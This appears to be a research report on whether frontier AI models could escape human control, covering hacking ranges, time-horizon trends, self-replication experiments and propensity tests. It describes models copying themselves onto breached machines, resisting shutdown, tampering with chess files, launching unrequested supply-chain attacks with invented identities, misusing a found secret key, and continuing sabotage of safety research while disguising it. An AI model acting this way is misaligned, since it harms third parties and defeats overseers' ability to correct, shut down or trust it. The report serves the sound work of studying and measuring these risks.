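The typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, as Help Net Security reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. Both models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, tested them experimentally and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

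AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A larger budget or a better agent design might well improve them. But the range was easier than its designers intended. A mistake in the network's set-up let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines, and one of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The results are therefore a floor only for the range as it ran, and a network without those gaps might have been harder.

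Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the range's security. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks without help.

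The accidental head start makes Zero Energy a somewhat better model of loss of control, because an agent that turned against its developer would already be inside the developer's network, with some access but no administrator's password. The agent would also be monitored, and people could shut it down once they noticed something wrong. A range that simulated this would end the run when a defender caught the agent. In April, AISI said it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, but Zero Energy still had no human or AI responders.

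### Time horizons and doubling times

Testers keep replacing easy tests with harder ones, which makes scores difficult to compare over the years. A time horizon puts models on a common scale. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model completes with a given reliability. AISI, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, describes how it calculates one for hacking:

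1. Each task gets a human time. Experts did more than a third of the tasks against the clock, and AISI relies on expert estimates for the rest.
2. Models attempt the tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.
3. From the success rates, AISI estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes.
4. AISI takes the most capable models at each date and fits an exponential curve to their horizons, which gives a doubling time.

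A common way to do the third step is to fit a logistic curve, which falls from near 1 for very short tasks towards 0 for very long ones:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p(t) to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/k). If h is four hours, the 80% horizon is one hour when k is 1 and two hours when k is 2. A model that completes four-hour tasks half the time may therefore be reliable only on much shorter ones. For escape from control, the 50% horizon may matter more if a system can try many times unnoticed, and the 80% horizon if one failure would expose it.

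In November 2025 AISI estimated that the hacking horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which raised the implied yearly growth from about 2.8-fold to nearly 6-fold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than both trends predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend or a single jump.

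The method was already near its limit by then. AISI's longest task takes a person 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five, and also completed the sixth when AISI removed the token limit. If a model succeeds at almost everything, its results don't show where the curve begins to fall, so h could be 20 hours or 200. AISI cannot calculate a horizon for these models without the token limit. It keeps the limit so that it can compare models, and accepts that the resulting figures understate what the models can do. The pre-Mythos trend is fairly stable when any one model is left out, with the doubling time staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

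AISI also estimated a doubling time from METR's tests of software engineering and got 4.2 months, close to its figure for hacking. The similarity is some evidence that hacking skill is growing along with general ability, though separate skills could also improve at the same rate.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the world was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" as AI moved towards systems that could build themselves without human control. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* traces his comments to AISI's research and cites its doubling-time estimates of eight months and under five months, adding only that the strongest models since February have improved faster still. A doubling time for hacking tasks supports the claim that AI abilities are growing quickly, but it doesn't measure whether AI systems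 can build their successors or whether people could still control them if they did.

### What a capability score leaves out

Lukošiūtė and Swanda object to treating a high score as direct evidence of risk. Risk assessment normally involves identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating how much harm it would do. Choosing an ability to test identifies a hazard, and the score partly helps to estimate how often it will occur. The rest of the assessment depends on who would use the ability. Attackers adopt a tool if it lowers their costs, lets them reach more victims, needs little expertise or gets past defences. The harm depends on who the attackers are and whether the tool lets them do something new.

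The main example is phishing, in which a fake message tricks someone into giving up a password or money. Language models could write convincing phishing messages early on, yet the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group recorded a sudden drop that year and attributed it to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. Difficulty writing the messages was probably not the main limit on phishing. Some scammers may even want unconvincing messages, because only the most gullible people reply to them. A test of how well models write phishing messages could therefore measure the wrong skill.

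Some of this evidence is now out of date. ITPro reports that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Two months earlier, Sanabria wrote that attackers used AI where it worked well, but that he had seen no rise in attacks on previously unknown flaws because criminals could still rely on old ones. Better reporting might explain part of the NCSC's increase. Even if the whole increase is real, it came several years after models could first write a good phishing message, which supports the view that a score alone is a poor guide to when harm will come.

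The argument is about misuse. The factors that lead criminals to adopt a tool mostly don't apply to loss of control, because an AI system acting without permission doesn't choose between AI and cheaper human labour. Loss of control depends instead on the system's motive and opportunity, which hacking tests also don't measure.

Rodriguez and colleagues try to narrow the gap for misuse by looking at each stage of an attack, from choosing a victim to stealing the data. They studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and identified seven typical patterns of attack. In each pattern they looked for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, money or skill. Tests then concentrate on the bottlenecks and measure how much AI reduces those requirements. A model that finds a new flaw in a day, when an expert would need months, lets many more people carry out the attack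 than a model that speeds up a stage that was already easy.

Applying this to Gemini 2.0 Flash, they concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale, without giving them fundamentally new abilities. The original security research that AISI saw in Zero Energy has weakened that conclusion. Their finding that tests concentrate on exploiting flaws and neglect reconnaissance, evasion and persistence (keeping access once inside) has held up better. This omission is serious for loss of control because a system that breaks out but is caught within the hour has not escaped human control, so evasion and persistence matter at least as much as the break-in.

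The bottlenecks would need to be identified again, however. Rodriguez and colleagues took them from human attackers, who start outside the victim's network and often struggle to get in. An agent on its developer's servers starts inside, and its hardest steps might be staying unnoticed or obtaining computers to run on. A similar study for loss of control would have to rely on imagined attacks and a small number of incidents, because it would have no equivalent of the 12,000 real cases.

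### How much warning remains

A test is saturated once the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. By July 2026, models were outgrowing the benchmarks for hacking as a US deadline for new testing standards approached, according to Constantin's *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy test even though AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would do so, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

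That failed prediction matters for the early-warning argument because AISI had excellent access to models and had been tracking their progress since 2023. The success rate on Zero Energy also went straight from 0% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra, with no earlier sign that a solution was near. By the time AISI published the result, public versions of the Astra models were available with filters against cyberattacks, so the warning came too late for anyone who wanted to prepare before the ability existed.

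The time it takes to build a range makes this worse. If horizons double every 4.7 months, they will more than double during the five months needed to build a range like Zero Energy. A range just beyond the best model when work starts may be easy for the best model when work ends. Testers therefore have to aim well past current ability, but if every model fails a range completely, they can't tell how fast models are getting closer to solving it.

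Partial scores can show progress before any model completes a test. On The Last Ones, the average number of steps completed rose before any model finished. Time and cost can still separate models that always succeed, as they did with the two Astra models. Some tests are also hard enough that scores can still rise. On FrontierCyber, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard ones, but none of the Elite ones, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It did better on Hard than on Medium, so the labels are only a rough guide to what a model will find difficult, and the Elite challenges may not stay unsolved for long.

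Testers can also update a test with recent security flaws. noze reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark but 39% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. The older flaws may have been easier, or the model may have seen some of them in training. Either way, the perfect score overstated how well the model would do on new flaws.

Tighter security around the tests may also lower scores. AISI used to give agents internet access in some cyber tests, to match what a real attacker would have. After agents used that access to act against real people, AISI paused its riskiest tests and introduced stricter internet controls and live monitoring, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Zero Energy ran with the internet off. That is a sensible precaution, but an agent might do better if it could look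 things up online, and testers who want to rule out a danger need to allow for that.

A developer can no longer argue that the best models are unable to take over a small, undefended network. It is still unclear whether they could do so while a competent security team watched, and testing them on a range with such a team could provide some warning. For weaker models, low scores are still somewhat reassuring, though that may not last. Haigh expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to trail the best models by four to six months and to match Astra's hacking skill during 2027. A saturated test can therefore still provide warning of what widely available models will soon be able to do, and nobody will be able to recall those models once people have copies.

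## Tests of whether a model can copy itself and keep running

A successful replication test ends with a working copy of a model on a second machine. This is closer to what people mean by losing control than the end of a hacking contest, when the agent submits a flag. Whoever controls the computer a model runs on can stop it. But if a copy is running on a machine that nobody authorised it to use, somebody has to find the machine and get its owner to act, and by then the copy may have made others.

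Autonomous replication means that a system makes and runs copies of itself without human help. Testers usually divide it into four abilities. The agent has to obtain computing resources, for example by renting a machine or breaking into one. It also has to obtain the model's weights, the very large files of numbers that make up a trained model. It then has to start the copy by installing software and getting the model to answer requests. Finally, the copy has to keep running when people try to remove it. An agent that copies only its own program and still sends its requests to the developer's model hasn't escaped, because the developer can cut it off.

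### Testing the abilities separately

ARC Evals, which later became METR, ran an early set of these tests. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) reports how four simple agents did on 12 tasks related to acquiring resources, copying themselves and adapting to new obstacles. The agents completed only the easiest tasks and made some progress on the harder ones. ARC Evals had chosen tasks easier than real replication, so these failures were fairly good evidence that the agents could not replicate. As ARC Evals warned, the failures were poor evidence about the next generation of models. Further training of the same models might also have produced much better agents.

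RepliBench, which AISI published in 2025, has 20 families of tasks covering the four abilities. In some of them, a model has to pass a financial service's identity checks or buy computing power from a cloud provider. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a Palisade study by Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. That score counts a task as passed if any one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model can score above 50% while failing most individual attempts. For example, if the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on only 7% of them has about a 52% chance of passing the task (1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52).

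The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks results on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. This trend is useful as an early warning because it shows fast progress on abilities that an escaping system would need.

The UK AI Security Institute nevertheless thought the models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions, where they would have to complete several actions in sequence without anyone noticing. The tasks are simplified versions of those actions. The leading models did best at getting money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto machines and keep their access. Even the good results on computing power may not carry over to real cloud accounts, which have identity checks. The institute had also seen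 no model try to replicate without being told to.

### Why passing the parts doesn't establish the whole

Suppose replication takes five steps and a model succeeds at each of them 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

A model with an average score of 80% would then replicate in only a third of its attempts. All the numbers in this example are invented.

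The average can also hide a weak step. If a model succeeds 97.5% of the time at each of four steps and 10% of the time at the fifth, it averages 80% but completes all five only 9% of the time. This matters for RepliBench because models did much better on its early stages than on its later ones.

Real steps are not independent, which can raise or lower the figure. Some machines are easier to work with than others, so successes tend to cluster. Suppose the model never fails on half the machines and succeeds at each step 60% of the time on the rest. The average success rate for each step is still 80%, but the chance of completing all five rises to 54%. Dependence can also lower the chance, because a separate test usually starts from a clean set-up, while each step in a real sequence starts from whatever the previous one left behind. A clumsy break-in may alert somebody who then interrupts the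 copying, or the agent may use up most of its working memory before the last step.

If the model can make three independent attempts at the whole sequence, its chance of succeeding at least once rises from 33% to 70%. If it can instead retry each failed step once, the chance is 82%, because each step then succeeds 96% of the time. Both figures assume that failures have no consequences. If half of all failed steps lead to the agent's discovery and removal, the chance with one retry per step falls to 53%. A test that allows retries without penalty may therefore overstate what a model could do on a monitored network, while banning retries may understate what it could do on a neglected one.

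Testers can avoid these problems by running the whole sequence in a single test. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai and at Palisade have both done this, but they defined the sequence very differently.

### The Fudan "red line"

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, gave two openly available models a command line and told them to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B in five of ten. A trial counted as a success only if it ended with a separate copy running independently of the original. Pan and colleagues concluded that the models had crossed one of the few "red lines" set out in international statements on AI safety. OpenAI and Google had recently rated their own, stronger models at the lowest level of risk for self-replication.

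Critics mostly accepted the result but thought the task was too easy to justify the conclusion. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a discussion of the paper on the LessWrong forum, a commenter pointed out that the models had copied a working installation to another folder on the same computer. A real escape might involve a lot of guesswork, running the model across many processors, and avoiding detection. The commenter added that an ordinary computer virus containing a language model could also be called self-replicating AI. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, another LessWrong post, describes the process as little more than copying and running files, writing simple scripts and checking for errors. It also criticizes gaps in the statistics. With ten trials per model, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 60% to 98% for Qwen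 and 24% to 76% for Llama, so the trials show that both models can do the task but give little evidence of which is better at it.

Pan and colleagues first ran the experiment on two machines connected by a local network, and the copying worked, so the complaint about a single computer is slightly unfair. They then moved to one isolated machine for safety, and the reported success rates come from that version.

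In a follow-up study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could copy themselves to a separate machine. The agent had to log in to a service that would give it the second machine, copy its program and weights there, and start both. The researchers had deliberately left some of the necessary software off the list of requirements, so the agent had to work out what was missing. Of the 32 models tested, 11 replicated at least once in ten trials. The best two succeeded in 70% of trials, and a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough for a personal computer, succeeded in 30%.

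Pan and colleagues argue that OpenAI and Google DeepMind got worse results because they did not elicit their models' full capabilities. That may be part of the explanation, but the tasks also differed. Google DeepMind's tests involved a Google Cloud account and OpenAI's involved a Bitcoin wallet, whereas the Fudan instruction included the passkey for the new machine, which removes most of the difficulty of obtaining computing resources. The Fudan test was harder in another way, because the agents had to copy themselves, while agents in the earlier tests had to install a separate small model.

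Success rates in the 2025 study rose with general ability. Their correlation with the models' average scores on LiveBench, a broad test of skills such as mathematics, coding and language, was 0.69, and no model averaging below 39 replicated. So the replication test was largely measuring general competence, and for these models a test that is much easier to run would have roughly predicted the results.

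### Breaking in and copying in one run

The Palisade study by Air and colleagues removed the supplied key. An agent had to find a flaw in a web application on another machine, use it to get login details and take over the machine, and then install a copy of a model that could answer requests. Press reports such as Min (2026), in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, described it as the first known demonstration of its kind. These are some of the results, leaving out attempts in which the model refused:

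| Model | Attempts | Took over the machine | Installed a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 25 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) |

OpenAI's GPT-5 produced no working copies in 47 attempts, and GPT-5.1 produced none in 85. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, succeeded in 12 of 36 attempts.

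A model's success rate at breaking in was a poor predictor of its success rate at copying itself. Opus 4 (released in May 2025) and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) took over the target machine at about the same rate, but one was about 14 times as likely as the other to finish copying itself. Of the two Qwen3.6 models, the one that broke in more often made fewer copies. These results are direct evidence against using hacking scores alone to rank models by their ability to replicate. The evidence is limited, though, because the target was so easy that every Claude model could take it over. Scores on a harder target might have ranked the models correctly.

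Opus 4.5's results are a real example of the arithmetic above. Air and colleagues recorded eight milestones, and on average the model reached each one in 86% of the attempts that had reached the previous one. It took over the machine in all 37 attempts, transferred the weights in 32 and started the software in 26, but the copy answered requests in only six, or 16%. Because each rate is calculated from the attempts that reached the previous milestone, multiplying the eight rates gives the exact overall success rate, whether or not the steps are independent. Multiplying scores from separate tests gives a less certain result.

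Some failures had more to do with the set-up than with the model. In the Qwen experiments, the agent that broke in had to start a second agent to do the copying, so that neither would run out of working memory. Qwen3.6-35B took over the machine 25 times but started the second agent only ten times, while Qwen3.6-27B started it 27 times out of 28. Dividing the work differently might have closed much of the gap between the two models.

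The Claude and GPT models did not copy themselves in these tests. The agents could not reach their own weights, which are on their developers' servers, so they installed the weights of Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 81% for Opus 4.6 is therefore how often it installed an openly available model on a poorly defended machine. To copy itself, it would first have to steal its own weights, and it would probably need much more hardware to run them. The Qwen models did copy their own weights, but anyone can download those. In some runs, mostly with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from a public website instead of transferring them from the first machine.

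Leaving out refusals is reasonable in a test of ability, but it makes some models' success rates much higher. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 attempts. With refusals counted as failures, it produced a working copy in 15% of attempts, and Qwen3.5-122B did so in 7%.

### Copies that make copies

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could attack another machine. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a rented machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and started a copy there, which did the same to a machine in Finland. The copy in Finland then reached a fourth machine in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. Each target had a different flaw, and every machine already had the address of the next target.

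One completed chain shows that this can happen, but not how often. A more controlled experiment measured the success rate of Qwen3.5-122B agents, which produced working copies in 19% of attempts against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. The researchers saved each successful copy and started the next stage from it. An agent with only one attempt at each stage would complete all three about once in a thousand tries. The targets changed between stages, so the fall from 19% to 6% doesn't necessarily mean that the copies were getting worse.

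In practice a copy could try many times. If each copy makes n attempts before somebody removes it, and each succeeds with probability p, it leaves n × p new copies on average. The population tends to grow if that number is above 1, which requires at least two attempts per copy at Opus 4.6's success rate of 81%, four at 33%, and 17 at 6%.

Air and colleagues report that one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion. At one attempt an hour, seventeen attempts would take less than a day, and ten days would allow 240. The copies would run out of targets well before they ran out of time, because each new machine has to be reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable processors. Qwen3.6-27B needs one high-end data-centre processor, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and few machines on the open internet have one. The researchers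 think finding such machines would probably be the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory, but they did not test whether a model could do it.

Their targets were also far easier than most real ones. Each had a single simple flaw and no firewall or intrusion detection, and the web application stored login details for the whole machine, which real applications rarely do. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that one expert compared the test environments to "soft jelly". In the same article, Jeffrey Ladish warns that the world is fast approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* accepts that self-replication is no longer purely theoretical but does not treat the study as a case of AI escaping.

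The evidence fits that middle position best. The study makes it hard to argue that models cannot do the copying. By itself, it does not support Ladish's forecast, which depends on finding targets, getting past defences and, for the strongest models, stealing the weights. The biggest gap is persistence, because a copy passed once it answered requests and nobody was trying to remove it. Moving large weight files and running a model on somebody else's processors both leave traces, so an owner might notice much sooner than the ten-day median suggests. But a copy would be harder to spot on the machines of companies that work with AI, because they move such files and run such models every day.

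### From replication to long campaigns

Security analysts have begun to use the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" for systems that could run attacks for weeks or months without human help. To qualify, a system must at least match a sophisticated criminal group, or about ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to $1 million on one operation. It would have to maintain its own computers, coordinate its copies, obtain money and processors, avoid detection and shutdown, and adapt as defences change. A human operator could do some of this work, but a system that had escaped its operator would have to do all of it itself.

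One 2026 forecast puts the first systems of this kind between late 2028 and mid-2030. It extends the trends in time horizons until they reach a month of human work, about 192 hours, at a 50% success rate. There are two calculations:

- In software engineering, METR's estimate for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 was 6 hours and 34 minutes. Getting from there to 192 hours takes log₂(192 / 6.57), or about 4.9 doublings. At seven months each, that is 34 months, which gives late 2028.
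- In hacking, AISI's estimate for mid-2025 was 1 hour and 20 minutes. That leaves about 7.2 doublings. At eight months each, they take 57 months, which gives spring 2030.

Both doubling times now look too long. Air and colleagues cite a more recent METR figure of roughly four months, and AISI has revised its own estimate to 4.7 months. With these figures, the same calculations give summer 2027 and spring 2028. Changing the doubling time by a few months moves the forecast by one or two years, so the dates are very uncertain.

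The forecast assumes that the trends continue and that the tests represent the abilities such a system would need. The second assumption is weaker, because neither set of tasks measures long-term secrecy, coordination among many copies, or adapting to an opponent. If a system needs all of these abilities, its arrival depends on whichever develops last. At 80% reliability, GPT-5.2's horizon falls from more than six hours to 55 minutes, so the date would be later for operations that can't tolerate mistakes. If the work required is six months instead of one, the original range moves to between 2030 and early 2032. The date could be earlier if the system can easily retry after failing.

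Even if the dates are right, they are estimates of when somebody could build such a system, and loss of control is unlikely with the early systems, according to the same forecast. An escaped system would have to keep itself running and pursue its own aims while several groups tried to shut it down. It might need tens or hundreds of high-end processors, compared with one for Qwen3.6-27B. It would also need its own weights, which are easy to get if they are public or the operator has given the system access to them. Otherwise, it would have to steal them from a developer with good reason to guard them.

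## Experiments on whether models use such abilities unasked

In the hacking and replication tests, models attacked machines because they were told to. To find out whether a model would do such things unasked, researchers give it an ordinary task, leave an unauthorised way of completing it available, and count how often the model uses it. Many of these experiments also make the permitted way very hard or impossible, since a model that can easily finish its task has little reason to look for another. Each experiment therefore gives a rate for one kind of situation, usually a difficult one.

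### Cheating at chess

In 2025 Palisade had AI models play chess against Stockfish, a much stronger program, in a setup where the models could access the files that stored the game. According to a summary in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), some models that were losing edited those files "in a substantial fraction of trials". These included OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which tampered with the game by default. All three are reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried tampering only after a hint that normal play would not succeed.

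The experiment showed that some models would cheat without being told to. This is a doubtful example of disobedience, though, because a model could read an instruction to win as permission to win by any means. Editing a file also takes almost no hacking skill. The difference between the two groups fits the idea that better problem-solvers search more widely for solutions, but the groups differed in training as well as ability. All of these models are now well behind the best ones.

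### Resisting shutdown

Palisade's shutdown experiments tested something closer to human control. In the largest set, described in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems. The model ran a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would run a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

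In that version, the models had a task to finish and no instruction to accept shutdown. Palisade then added an instruction to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 2% in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the instruction said that shutdown came first even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its resistance fell to 2% only when the instruction said that shutdown had priority over "literally any other instruction".

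Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, objected in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* that the instructions were ambiguous, because the models were told to solve the problems and to allow shutdown, and could not do both. They tested this by building a similar environment and changing the instructions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran each version 1,000 times and used a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting even a brief look around the file system before shutting down as a failure.

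| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

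With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate in that exact situation is probably below 0.3%. The clearer instructions also ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. If the models had a strong drive to survive, the threat of replacement should have provoked at least some resistance.

The models' written reasoning supports the same explanation. After the plain warning, Gemini did not comply immediately in 16% of runs, and in 89% of those its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. A commenter on the post objected that the original warning had been clear enough, since someone who had agreed to give up their pen during a maths quiz would not try to hide it. One of the researchers replied that the situation was more like an escape room, where a player told that taking the next key will end the game early might assume that this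 is another puzzle.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda also tested Palisade's clarified prompts, which worked less well than their own. They took this as further evidence that the models' behaviour depends heavily on wording. But they did not test Grok 4, the model that had resisted most, so their results do not show that better wording would have stopped it from resisting.

The rest of the dispute is about which causes of shutdown avoidance are worrying. Staying on helps with almost any task, so a model with no lasting goal of survival could still conclude in each new session that it should avoid shutdown. A commenter argued that this is enough to create the danger people fear, and that explicit instructions block only the bad behaviour someone anticipated. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that if developers can set a model's goals and limits in plain language, and the model follows them, the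 worst problems become much easier to handle. The experiment can't settle this, because it tested only one limit, which the researchers already knew they needed.

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but gives reasons not to infer much about catastrophe from this. The task involved no serious harm, the evidence comes from one task in one study, and one of the 13 models accounted for most of the resistance that remained after the instructions were made clear. These points count strongly against a general survival drive, but less against an accidental loss of control, in which an operator writes an unclear instruction and a capable agent pursues the wrong part of it. The operator's machine stays on in either case, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda consider the accidental risk legitimate.

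### Attacking outsiders in a simulation

After AI agents attacked real open-source projects in 2026, AISI built a test of whether models would carry out supply-chain attacks unasked. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker puts malicious code into software that other people use, and so reaches everyone who installs it. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes the results.

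The model gets a difficult security challenge and learns that earlier attempts have failed. Internet access seems to be on by accident. The challenge doesn't involve any outside software project, but attacking one might help the model solve it. Nothing in the test is real, because other AI models make up the results of every command. AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity in GPT-6 Astra to see what the model itself would do.

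Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In some runs, Astra invented identities to deceive the project's developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews. Such long, deliberate sequences of actions are much harder to explain as a misunderstanding than a failure to run one command is.

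Instructions still made a large difference. When AISI stated that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra acted against outside targets in 4 of 49 runs on a subset of scenarios, down from 26 under the original wording. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published before AISI's report, gives other counts from AISI's testing: 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% rate is well below 29.2%, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model.

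Even the lowest rate, two in 500 (0.4%), matters if many agents are at work. If runs were independent and the rate held, the chance of at least one such violation in 1,000 runs would be 1 − 0.996^1000, or about 98%. Testers and developers routinely run agents that many times.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received only an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automatic. OpenAI reports that Astra tried to ask in 81% of runs chosen as likely to produce such behaviour, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automatic messages. A person who answered "no" might have stopped some of these attacks, but in long unattended runs there may be nobody to answer.

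### Sabotaging safety research

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* tested four Claude models as research agents inside a simulated AI company. In some of the 297 scenarios, the research threatened the model's own continued operation. AI graders looked for sabotage in the records, and people checked the graders' work.

None of the models sabotaged the research spontaneously. In a second test, AISI gave each model records of sabotage that another model had produced, cut off partway and presented as the tested model's own earlier work. The tested model could report the problem and correct it, or carry on. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did.

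Testing whether a model starts sabotage unprompted gives more direct evidence of whether it would act against its developer than testing whether it continues sabotage already under way. The continuation test matters mainly when several agents share work and one takes over what another began. A model that continues sabotage might also be more likely to start it in an untested situation, but UK AISI says this link is unclear.

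Mythos Preview's visible output also disagreed with its private reasoning more often. This happened in 65% of cases where the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI does not know why. If those shares applied to all continued sabotage, Mythos Preview would be disguising sabotage in about 4.6% of all continuation tests and Opus 4.6 in about 0.2%, a proportionally much wider gap than between their rates of continued sabotage, 7% and 3%. A supervisor who saw only the output would miss most of these cases, so a test that counts only how often models continue sabotage understates the difference between them.

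### Whether the stronger model is the more inclined one

If skill and inclination rose together, hacking scores would be a better guide to loss of control than their designers claim. AISI's simulation seems to support this. Astra is clearly the stronger hacker, having solved the Zero Energy range, which Sol never did. It also attacked outsiders more than four times as often. OpenAI's own tests, and one by Apollo Research, point the other way:

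| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed an unrequested supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: attacked a decoy during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI: worked around a warning or access block | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI: caused an unwanted outcome in office tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Apollo Research: falsified data labels | 36% | 0.17% |

The decoy test is the most similar to AISI's. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym and planted a second flag in the surrounding test system. A model could get this decoy only by attacking something outside its task. Astra left the decoy alone even though it solved the assigned problem in just 1.3% of runs, so its good behaviour was not due to the legitimate route being easy.

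OpenAI designed this test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026. It did not train Astra on copies of the test, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks during training. Astra may have learned to leave the test system alone but not outside projects. OpenAI warns that a result of zero does not show that Astra would respect every boundary.

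Another OpenAI comparison was closer to ordinary work. The company took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and had each model produce the next turn while another model simulated the tools. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one flagged case, the user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service's settings and used it without permission to read messages as that service. The monitor flagged Astra less often than Sol in most categories, but more often for searching out login details. This matters here because attackers often use stolen login details to get further into a network.

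Comparing two models cannot establish whether capability causes inclination. Astra and Sol differ in skill, training data and what their developer rewarded, and any of these differences could explain either set of results. Including GPT-5.5 doesn't help much. The rate in AISI's test rises with each newer model, but three models would fall in this order by chance one time in six.

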